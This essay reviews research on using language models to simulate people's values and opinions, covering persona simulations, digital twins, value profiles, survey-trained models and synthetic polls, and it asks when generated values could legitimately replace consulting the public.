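GPT-4o got the direction of both gender differences wrong and greatly exaggerated the political ones. Conformity, tradition and security rise steadily with age among the survey's European respondents, but showed no consistent pattern with age among GPT-4o's personas. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the sizes of the differences aren't strictly comparable, because it rated replies while the Europeans answered survey questions.

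A much newer model did little better with the same kind of information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied 1,052 adults in the United States for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since rerun their simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Given only a person's demographics, Claude matched 60.4% of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. In a check on 200 participants, the demographic simulations gave the same answers as the people they represented 61% of the time, and the same answers as a simulation with no information about anyone 75% of the time.

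In the title of a 2025 article that Park and colleagues cite, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warn that models replacing human participants can "harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups". Flattening makes the members of a group look more alike than they are. In the American data, the demographic simulations' answers had only 70% of the spread of real people's answers. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found a similar problem with ChatGPT, whose personas gave ratings that were close to people's on average but varied too little.

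A model can flatten groups and exaggerate the differences between them at the same time. If every simulated conservative gives the typical conservative answer, conservatives look more uniform than they are and further from liberals. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) and colleagues at the Pew Research Center report both inflated differences between groups and some answers that look almost universal. This is a serious defect in a method for finding values, because someone like a devout Christian who supports abortion rights may have concerns that are missing from the stereotypes of both groups.

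### Value profiles

Russo's team had more success when it gave models values instead of identities. Its method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values in the team's list appears in people's explanations across the whole dataset.
2. For each topic, fit a separate set of shares, which starts from the overall ones and can depart from them.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles as there were human judgments, about 32. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to one.
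4. Put one profile in each prompt and ask the model for a verdict and a reason.

The second step uses a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of shares are when the shares must add up to 100%. In standard use, the overall shares count as a small number of imaginary observations. The team set this number to 10, so a topic's own data soon outweigh the overall average. For example, if harmony makes up 4% of mentions overall but 15 of 90 mentions on one topic, its fitted share for that topic is (10 × 0.04 + 15) / (10 + 90), or 15.4%.

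The model might condemn the parent who won't pay a brother's tuition if the profile weights care at 0.5, responsibility at 0.3 and harmony at 0.2. With a profile that puts autonomy first, it might defend the parent.

| | Without profiles | With profiles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from people's verdicts, all dilemmas | 22 points | 8 points | – |
| Gap from people's verdicts, divided dilemmas | 31 points | 5 points | – |
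| Top ten values' share of mentions | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
| Entropy of values within a dilemma | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The team reports a 64.3% gain in alignment and a 13.1% gain in diversity. The alignment gain is in verdicts, not values. It corresponds to the fall from 22 points to 8 when the profiles are compared with a panel that drew its answers from all ten models, previously the closest match to people. The diversity gain appears to be the rise in entropy from 0.46 for ordinary model answers to 0.52 for the profiles, a little over half the distance to people's 0.57.

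These gains are large, but the team took its value shares from the same dilemmas it used for testing, and describes no separate test set. Each dilemma contributes little to the shares for its topic, so this probably didn't inflate the results much. But without a separate test set, nobody knows whether the profiles would work for new topics, or for a public that doesn't use Reddit.

Part of the gain in diversity is also built in, since a model that has to reason from harmony will mention harmony. The improvement in verdicts is more impressive because the profiles contained no verdicts. But anything that makes a model vary its verdicts will help where people are evenly split, which may be why the gap ended up smaller on divided dilemmas than on the rest, the reverse of the usual pattern. Variation can't be the whole explanation, because profiles drawn from the six broad categories of Moral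 Foundations Theory, such as care, loyalty and purity, brought no improvement. The team did not try drawing the 60 values with equal probability, which would have shown how much the human frequencies contributed.

Telling a model to apply a value may not make it reason like someone who holds that value, either. Before settling on their final method, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write replies that each expressed a chosen value. Only 11.25% of the replies matched the intended value.

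### Training on survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself, rather than adding a profile to the prompt. They used answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the population's sex, age and education. They kept the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services.

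A language model then received one person's demographics and answers, and wrote a request to a chatbot with two replies, one that the person would prefer and one that they would not. For a respondent who thinks children should learn obedience, for example, the request might come from a parent asking what to do about a daughter who argues back. The process produced about 500,000 such examples.

For five of the countries, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B to favour the preferred replies. They tested these models on a different framework, GLOBE, which scores societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. The models answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. Training reduced the average distance between a model's scores and its country's real scores by 27.7% for India, 15.7% for Japan and amounts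 in between for Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The abstract describes the top figure as relative to "strong baselines", but the baseline for that figure in the results is the same model without training or cultural prompting.

Two comparisons suggest that the survey answers were responsible for the improvement in predictions. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be due to chance. The team also repeated its process for India using invented personas instead of survey respondents. With the same number of examples, the personas reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey answers by 18.1%.

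The team then recruited 176 people to judge pairs of replies and choose the one more typical of values in their country. Of these, 104 compared the survey-trained models with the untrained one. The probability of choosing the survey-trained model's reply was 72% in India and 71% in Japan, but only 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The other 72 people compared the survey-trained models with a model trained on choices that 3,500 people had made between chatbot answers. They chose the survey-trained model's reply 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

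These judgments probably overstate how noticeable the change would be in ordinary use, because the team picked the 36 prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most. The question also makes it hard to tell whether a chosen reply reflects people's values or a stereotype of them. An evaluator may choose a reply about family duty as typically Indian without sharing that value or knowing many people who do.

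Most of the differences between countries disappeared during training. A simple program could identify which of the five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using their original survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated examples, compared with 20% for guessing. The examples therefore kept much of what distinguishes the countries, but the trained models retained only about 18% of the variation between countries, or 30% with another training method.

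The larger limitation is that Agarwal and colleagues scored each model against one average per country, and GLOBE's averages come from middle managers. The generated data preserved disagreement among people within each country, but the team did not test whether the trained models did. A model could match India's average exactly without reflecting any disagreement among Indians.

### Simulating particular people

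A digital twin is a simulation of one person, built from that person's own data. To build theirs, Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours. It asked for their life story and views on society, and followed up on their answers. The participants then answered surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

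Claude read the material on one person at a time and predicted answers that it had not seen. The researchers excluded 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. In the table's right-hand column, 0% represents guessing the most common answer and 100% represents people's own consistency over two weeks.

| What the model had | Answers matched | Progress from guessing to people's own consistency |
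|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, plus training on other people's answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

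The trained version used Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, and learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. The other simulations did not have access to those answers.

These results are often reported in a more flattering form, as a percentage of how accurately people repeat their own answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, cites an earlier finding from the same project that interview-based simulations scored 85% on this measure. Interview-based simulations now reach 87%, but guessing the most common answer reaches 75%. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, matched 72% of answers, or 88% of what people managed when they repeated the test. Such percentages mean little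 without the score for guessing. The same paper warns that surveys used in earlier tests may overlap with the models' training data.

Simulations that predict individuals fairly well can still misrepresent the group. Simulated answers varied less than real ones, although combining interviews and surveys raised their spread from 70% to 87% of the real spread. The simulated people were also too ideologically consistent. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in those using both interviews and surveys. A simulated public would thus have too few people with unusual combinations of views. When Claude had the richer data, the gap in accuracy between people who attend religious services at different rates grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points, although the gaps for politics, education and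 income shrank.

The extra data did not help with the money games, in which people decided things like how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data, compared with 0.28 for always predicting the average choice. The simulations tended to choose what would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews are better at capturing the values people express than how those values affect behaviour when something is at stake. If so, a twin may predict what a person would say about honesty better than it predicts whether they would lie.

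Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and others have related interests, though the study's design and data collection predate the companies. The paper nevertheless reports that a conventional statistical method with no language model matched 72.6% of answers, almost exactly as many as Claude did with the combined data. But that method has to learn from other people's answers to the same question, so unlike Claude it can't attempt a question that nobody has answered.

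### How much human data is enough?

The study by Park and colleagues offers the clearest evidence because it tested several kinds of data on the same people. Demographics alone were almost useless for prediction. Either a survey or an interview closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing and the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. Using both closed two thirds of it, so each supplies some information the other lacks. Interviews did better on work, religion and class, and surveys did better on attitudes.

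Two-hour interviews may be longer than necessary. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened transcripts kept about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell even less, to 68.7%, when the researchers turned the full transcripts into bullet points, so the content of the interviews mattered far more than how people expressed themselves.

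The group-level methods need less from each person but are less specific. PLURAL used existing survey answers from 100 people per country and was limited mainly by training, not by a shortage of data. Dynamic Moral Profiling needs no information about the individuals it imitates, but Russo's team drew its profiles from more than 50,000 explanations of people's judgments. A developer who wanted profiles for a neglected topic would first have to collect explanations on it.

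These methods still require asking people. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. Asking the participants a single question directly would be far cheaper. Simulation becomes attractive when there are thousands of questions, such as the 31,000 situations in ValuePrism, because no panel would answer them all.

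It is also unclear whether success on surveys would carry over to listing values. The General Social Survey offers answers that researchers wrote in advance, so a simulation only has to choose among them. A two-hour interview might well reveal why a woman with a violent father would rather not call him on his birthday, which a description of her age, race and politics could not. But none of these studies asked simulated people to name what mattered in a dilemma and then compared their answers with those of the real people they were modeled on.

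### Questions without a survey

Simulated people could be most useful for questions that no survey has asked, but their record looks weakest there. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. The system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would support for Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the same pattern in an earlier test of language models. Years of published results exist for frequently asked questions, so a model may partly be reproducing old polls.

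Adding more simulated people does little to reduce the error. When Verasight increased its simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 people, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Surveying more real people reduces random error, but simulated people all share the model's biases.

Errors were even larger within groups, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. THESEUS pulled every party towards an even split, whereas the Pew simulations exaggerated differences between groups, so developers can't apply one standard correction to all such systems. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at Pew (2026) conclude that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

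Elections provide a stricter test because the votes are counted after the prediction is made. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, and points out that forecasting an election doesn't require talking to anyone. An election forecast can be checked against the vote count, but there is no such count of how many people think honesty matters more than a friend's feelings, so the only way to check a prediction of people's values is to ask at least some of them.

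Deliberation makes prediction harder, because people may change their minds after hearing arguments that are new to them. None of these studies tested whether a simulation could predict people's views after deliberation. Park and colleagues measured answers twice, but the participants did not discuss the questions with each other in between.

Their five social-science experiments come closest to testing whether simulated people change their minds as real people do, since each measured how a change in circumstances affected responses. In simulations built from interview and survey data, effect sizes correlated strongly with the real ones (0.92) but were too large by a median factor of 4.9. For demographic simulations, the factor was 8.2. An experiment on dehumanisation and violence found no significant effect in the real participants but a clear one in the demographic simulations. These results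 suggest that members of a simulated assembly might change their minds much more readily than members of a real one, though there were only five experiments, and participants read short scenarios rather than arguing with other citizens.

Moral Graph Elicitation would be a convenient setting for a direct test. Researchers could interview participants, have a model predict which values cards they would write and which changes they would judge wiser, and then run the process with them. The predictions would need to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind. Many people probably leave a deliberation with most of the views they brought, so a simulation could score well overall while missing every change the deliberation produced.

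## When could generated values replace asking the public?

Even an accurate forecast of people's values might not be an acceptable substitute for asking them. Few people defend replacing the public entirely, though some come close. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users". In the forum post *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, language models represent groups such as liberals and environmentalists in drafting a constitution for AI. The model representing liberals is prompted to emphasise equal opportunity and social justice, so the group's values come largely from whoever wrote the prompt.

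Sorensen and colleagues do not propose replacing public consultation with generated values. They restrict ValuePrism and Kaleido to research, grant access only on individual request, and warn of a possible bias towards majority values. They also chose a licence that classes the dataset as medium-risk, and they fear that others might use it to police speech or promote certain values. The visitors to Delphi who supplied the situations had agreed to let researchers record and study their queries, which is different from letting a company build a product on them. But these restrictions apply only to this dataset and model. A developer could ask a newer model for a fresh list, so the general case for substitution has to be considered separately.

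### The case for substitution

Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, gives the most detailed version of the case. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, presented it as a personal idea and not as the company's plan. He starts from the fact that technology companies mostly decide by themselves how their models should behave, and worries that commercial incentives will settle these questions if nobody builds a better process. His alternative is simulated deliberative democracy. It imitates mini-publics, which are small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. It has four steps:

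1. Developers collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, while the developers record them. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Developers train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background text.
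4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and software combines their conclusions, for instance by a vote.

Leike prefers background texts to demographics because people in the same demographic group often disagree. Demographic personas have a poor record, which supports this choice.

Unlike ValuePrism, Leike's proposal starts with people deliberating. He also wants people to take part in every important decision. He intends the simulation as an inexpensive approximation for questions that no assembly could get to. For example, a public could help write a chatbot's constitution but could not judge every training example the constitution applies to.

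He imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that lets the user object. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public to discuss whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the discussion or join in. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the user could send the case to human reviewers, and it could then enter ChatGPT's training.

#### Cost

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with AI, three of them commercial products. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, and eight cited cost. Leike puts the cost of a reasonably representative mini-public at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could run one for each of a million questions.

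ValuePrism's lists cost about 3.4 cents per situation. The cost of Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is harder to establish, but it can be roughly estimated from participants' time. Half of the 500 participants finished within 15 minutes, which suggests a total of about 125 hours for three prompts. Sorensen's team aimed to pay its raters at least $15 to $25 an hour. At those rates, the participants' time would cost between $600 and $1,000 per prompt, excluding recruitment and GPT-4. That is roughly 20,000 to 30,000 times the price of a generated list.

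The comparison makes generation look cheaper than it is in practice. Paying people to check ValuePrism's entries cost about $1.50 per situation, about 45 times as much as generating them, so a developer who wants a checked list will spend most of the money on people. A values card can also apply to many conversations, whereas each ValuePrism list covers a single action. Still, the cost gap is too large for corrections like these to close.

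#### Breadth and the people who never take part

A model can name considerations that nobody in a small panel thinks of, which is one reason Sorensen's team used GPT-4. Some advocates argue that simulation can similarly represent people whom consultations miss, since consultations mostly reach people with the time and confidence to speak. Eight of the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed suggested using simulation to make data more diverse. Leike points out that a simulated panel can include any background, even a combination so specific that no living person has it. But he cautions that researchers can check a simulated participant against reality only if a real person with that background exists.

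*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) offers some evidence for this use. When researchers had answers from fewer than 30% of participants, adding a model's predictions gave a better estimate of what all participants preferred. But the predictions were more accurate for younger, more liberal and more educated participants. Agnew and colleagues cite a similar finding that earlier models poorly reproduced the opinions of older, religious and widowed people. A model used to fill in for less educated people missing from a consultation may therefore represent them less accurately than it represents those who took part.

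Six of the reviewed proposals argued that simulation protects participants from harm. This is an advantage for a subject such as abortion, because nobody has to recount a painful decision to a chatbot. Leike also mentions privacy. An organiser could give a simulated panel a case that depends on confidential information, which they could not show to strangers.

#### What would substitution replace?

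The case for simulating the public is much stronger if the public would otherwise not be consulted at all. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the published documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The documents often left unclear who had chosen these objectives and rarely explained which should take priority in a conflict. A generated list of values would at least give outsiders something specific to criticise.

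Developers have sometimes consulted the public. Anthropic did so for Collective Constitutional AI. A speech published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, describes an assembly held in partnership with OpenAI that used an online tool to prioritise competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. These cases weaken the argument that consultation is impractical, at least for broad principles.

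Cheap simulation could also replace consultations that would otherwise have happened. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation is slower, more expensive or more likely to meet resistance. A simulated panel might improve decisions at a company that has never consulted anyone, but it might also lead a company that already runs an annual assembly to cancel it. Nobody has measured which effect is more common, so supporters of substitution can't assume that simulation will only be used where there was no consultation before.

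### Would perfect prediction be enough?

Agnew and colleagues divide the objections to substitution into practical ones, which better models may overcome, and intrinsic ones, which they say no improvement can remove. The practical objections include invented answers, poor coverage of minority opinion, and value lock-in, in which a model continues to reflect the attitudes of the period its training text came from. A model trained before 2018, for example, would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns shifted after March of that year. Sorensen and colleagues do not plan to update ValuePrism, so its lists will stay as GPT-4 wrote them in 2023.

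Current simulations are far from perfect. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey data from South Korea's public deliberation on two nuclear reactors, and concludes that its results are evidence against letting simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. If a future model could predict without error which values any public would name after deliberating, and keep up as opinions changed, the practical objections to replacing the public would disappear, and the intrinsic ones could be judged separately.

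#### Output legitimacy

A model that perfectly predicted the results of a real deliberation would do well on output legitimacy. Klingefjord and colleagues add that outcomes should be verifiable in some way, but nobody could know that the model was perfect without asking real people and comparing the answers.

If researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions and every prediction was right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 mistakes in a million questions. This check would cost $20 million if each question needed its own $200,000 mini-public, but less if each panel handled several questions. Leike wants developers to keep checking some results against real people, and he expects the simulation to do worse on very unusual views. A random sample of 100 might include few or no questions that involve such views. Better prediction can therefore let developers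 ask the public less often, but they would still have to ask sometimes.

#### Consent

Even a perfect prediction of the public's values lacks input legitimacy, because the public contributed nothing to the decision. Similarly, a man who knows for certain that his friend would lend him her car still needs to ask before he takes it, because his right to use it depends on her actually giving permission.

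It is sometimes acceptable to act without asking people first. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, because waiting for an answer could kill them. Leike's million small questions are a little like this, since asking the public about each one is impossible. But the public, unlike an unconscious patient, can answer some questions, so a developer could ask people whether they want a simulation to settle the small ones, which ones it should settle, and when it should stop.

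The most promising reply to the objection from consent is that people could choose to delegate decisions to a model. Agnew and colleagues accept that people may wish to give up their role as participants, but argue that an inclusive process would ask them first. They also suggest that participants should help set the agenda and then monitor whether their substitutes represent them. On that view, perfect prediction could make it reasonable for people to delegate, but a prediction that they would delegate does not replace their agreement.

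The limited evidence so far suggests that voters have little enthusiasm for electing an AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes an "AI mayor" that stood for election in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people. Its support fell in later elections, and in 2022 it received only 516 votes. But people who refuse to elect an AI as mayor might still accept one that handles minor questions about a chatbot.

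#### Accountability and the chance to object

Leike lists unclear accountability among his proposal's drawbacks. If a simulated panel makes a bad decision, people can read the discussion and adjust the system, but no person made the decision, so nobody is to blame. This seems too pessimistic. Someone chose the question, the simulated panelists' backgrounds and the method of combining votes, and a company put the answer into a product. People would still make these choices even if the simulation predicted perfectly, so the company could still be responsible for them. A real mini-public has a similar problem, because its members disband afterwards and voters cannot remove them from office.

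People who have a right to contest a decision need more than a correct result. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that affected communities should help choose a simulation's scenarios and assumptions before anyone builds it. It adds that before the results inform policy, these communities should get a plain-language account of them and of what the model can't capture, and a formal chance to dispute the interpretation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic consent includes the power to withdraw it, so people need a way to raise problems together after a product's release.

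Even a model that perfectly predicted users' objections would not give those users any power. If it predicts that 12% of users would object to a chatbot that recommends kind lies, the developer can still ignore them. If the same users have a formal channel for objecting, the developer must at least answer them, and they may discover one another and organise. Agnew and colleagues make the related point that a simulated participant will not report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist.

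With either method, a developer could grant people rights that address these objections. Leike's objection button would let ChatGPT's users challenge individual answers, which the MGE trial did not allow. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that an AI agent take part in a discussion for someone who is absent. This is closer to appointing a representative than to being simulated by a stranger, because the absent person writes the agent's input and can inspect and correct what it said.

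#### Learning by taking part

Some people find out what they value only by working through cases. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) held two workshops with the editors of a Nordic encyclopedia to set standards for its AI interface. The editors worked on machine-written text and turned their judgments into a written standard. Enni and colleagues argue that an experienced editor may see at once that an answer is wrong without being able to state the rule in advance. The editors were professionals, not a sample of the public, but other people may also be unable to state their own rule for honesty until they see a particular lie.

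Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, found something similar with 12 people who used language models for research. The participants kept diaries of answers that did not fit the situation, then worked out in workshops which values had been at risk. They experienced the problems mostly as unexpected responses or breakdowns in a task, and less as violations of an abstract principle. One response they proposed was to stop engaging with the model, which a simulated participant cannot do on anyone's behalf.

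Without any workshops, a perfect model could produce the standard the editors would have written, but the editors would not have practised applying it and would be less prepared to revise it when new cases arose. This matters more when the people who take part also have to use the result, as the editors do every day. In MGE, many participants reported learning something, but only 500 people took part, and the millions who might use the resulting model would have learned nothing from the process. Learning is therefore a good reason for wide and repeated participation, but a weaker one for a single small panel.

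Agnew and colleagues also think that researchers lose understanding when they study a model instead of people. They imagine an alien who wanders into a laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher has no reason to think that this number reflects a preference, because interpreting a person's answer relies on being able to imagine trading places with that person. Perfect prediction would weaken this objection considerably. If the model's "two" always matched what a person would have answered, the researcher could interpret it as that person's answer, but could ask follow-up questions only if the model predicted those answers too.

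#### Predicting which people?

Perfect prediction also needs a clear target, and Leike's proposal has more than one. He wants the simulation to represent the values people have today. He also suggests making the simulated participants better informed and more willing to compromise than real ones, though he acknowledges that this makes them less faithful to real people. He eventually hopes to make them more intelligent without changing their values, but notes that people's values often change as they learn to think more critically.

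A real panel might split evenly on whether a chatbot may recommend a kind lie, while a more patient simulated panel agrees that it should recommend telling the truth tactfully. The simulated panel's answer may be wiser, but it no longer predicts what the public would decide, and no equally patient real panel exists to check it against. A developer who adopts it needs to defend it on its merits or get people to endorse it.

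Elicitation also falls short of the standards of Agnew and colleagues, who want participants to help set the agenda, influence development and have some form of recourse. MGE's participants did not choose the three prompts and could vote only on links that GPT-4 proposed. Asking people for their values meets more of these requirements than generating a list does, but not necessarily all of them.

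### Synthetic values from an institute that elicits them

The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed MGE, has trained a model on synthetic data. On the grant page for the institute's *Wise AI* project, Klingefjord describes two stages of work. The institute had already worked with OpenAI to gather data about people's values. It would next generate synthetic data "according to these theories", meaning the theories of moral learning behind MGE, and use it to train an open model. On its list of projects, the institute called this second stage a "large-scale synthetic moral graph".

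WiseLLama-8B was trained on conversations whose values came from a language model. In its description of the model, the Meaning Alignment Institute says these conversations began with harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. It does not mention any values elicited from the public, so elicitation seems to have contributed only the theory and the format.

The institute makes modest claims for the model. It wants the model to give more nuanced and helpful answers to difficult questions, and warns that an understanding of values based on synthetic data may not match real ethical considerations. It does not claim that any public chose or approved the values. The institute also says that the value tags in the model's answers make its decision-making transparent. That claim is too strong without further tests, because the team trained the model to write the tags, and a tag may name a plausible value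 that had little influence on the answer.

Klingefjord and colleagues hold that a value in a legitimate alignment target should be attributable to a group of people. WiseLLama-8B's values don't meet that standard, as far as the model's description shows. This would be a serious inconsistency if the institute had offered the model as an example of public input, but synthetic data is a reasonable choice for testing whether a small model can learn to use values in this format. The grant page lists needing a bigger moral graph than expected as one likely cause of failure, and 500 interviews had produced only 85 cards.

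On the project page, the developers also promised an academic paper and an evaluation by crowdworkers. According to the model's description, there is no paper, and the description includes no such evaluation. We therefore can't tell from WiseLLama-8B whether synthetic values work as well as elicited ones. A useful comparison would be to train one model on each kind, using the same questions and the same number of examples, and ask people who had not seen either set of values to judge the answers.

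### Which uses need the public?

A list of values can serve many purposes, and most of them don't require anyone's consent.

| Use | What it requires | Could generated values be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging text | Labels that match how people read the text | Yes, after a check against people's own labels |
| Checking a consultation for omissions | Breadth | Yes, for suggesting gaps, but people must judge whether they matter |
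| Prompting participants | Breadth, without steering the answers | Only after people have answered unaided |
| Drafting training data | Examples that follow an agreed standard | Yes, if the standard has another source and people check samples |
| Setting an alignment target | Coverage, consent and a way to object | Not alone, for a product that affects the public |

#### Tagging and checking

A researcher counting how often honesty comes up in a million online comments needs consistent labels. If the model mislabels a comment, the count will be off, but the count doesn't set rules for anyone. The researcher can have people label a few hundred comments without seeing the model's answers and measure how often they agree with the model.

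A model can suggest a wide range of values, which makes it useful for finding omissions in a consultation. Suppose 200 people have described what matters when someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, and nobody has mentioned the friend's right to make an informed decision. If a generated list includes this right, the organisers have a reason to go back and ask about it. A mistaken suggestion does little harm, because participants can reject it. But the list can't show that the consultation is complete, since people may hold a religious objection that neither the participants nor the model mentioned.

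The model can't supply the number of people who share a concern either. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation on street design, points out that a simulated audience may suggest which questions people will ask, but not how many of them needed to ask. A city needs to know that share to decide whether an omission matters. Similarly, a developer who adds the friend's right to know still has to find out whether it matters to 2 out of 200 people or to 120 of them.

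#### Prompting participants

Showing people a generated list of values can help those who struggle to put their own into words, but it can also anchor people's answers to the first suggestions they see. Someone who would have talked about betrayal may tick "honesty" because it is listed and close enough.

Organisers can limit this anchoring by asking an open question first and saving the answers, then showing the list and recording any additions separately. If 30 of 200 people mention trust unaided and another 90 select it from the list, the 30 already had trust in mind, while the other 90 either recognised it as important or merely agreed with a suggestion. To measure the anchoring, organisers could show the list to a random half of the participants before the open question and compare how varied the two halves' answers are.

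A model can also support participants without suggesting any values. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses a system that helps people with different views find common ground, and examines whether such tools could ease the trade-offs between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality. The system avoids the objection from consent because people still take part and the model reduces the work of bringing their views together, though a biased mediator could still influence the result.

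#### Drafting training data

Training may take hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than the public could write. It is important whether a model only applies a standard or also invents it. Collective Constitutional AI and *PLURAL* took their standards from people and used a model to apply them. With WiseLLama-8B, a language model also determined which considerations mattered.

Even when the standard comes from the public, a model has to interpret it. "Be honest" and "be kind" don't settle what to say about a friend's dull novel, and the model's choices across thousands of examples become the product's policy. Developers can limit the model's influence by having members of the public review a random sample, along with the examples on which several models disagree most. A pattern of errors would be a reason to revise the written standard as well as delete the faulty examples.

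#### Setting an alignment target

The values in an alignment target for a widely used chatbot need to be more than plausible, because they affect people who had no part in writing them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but supports using them in the informal public debate around those decisions. A company's rules for a chatbot fall somewhere between the two. They are not laws, and users can often switch to a competitor, but they can shape what millions of people read about abortion or religion.

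The stakes also differ between products. A small firm that makes a recipe assistant could reasonably start from a generated list of values and correct it as users complain, because a user who dislikes the assistant's values loses little by switching to another assistant. The same approach would be hard to defend for a system that decides who receives a public benefit, because the people it affects can't opt out and a mistake could cost them their income.

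Between these cases, a generated list can serve as a provisional target if its developer labels it as machine-made, publishes it and sets a date for consulting the public on it. The consultation could then focus on the entries people dispute and the values the list omits. A provisional list can easily become permanent, especially when the product sells well and nobody outside the company can enforce the date.
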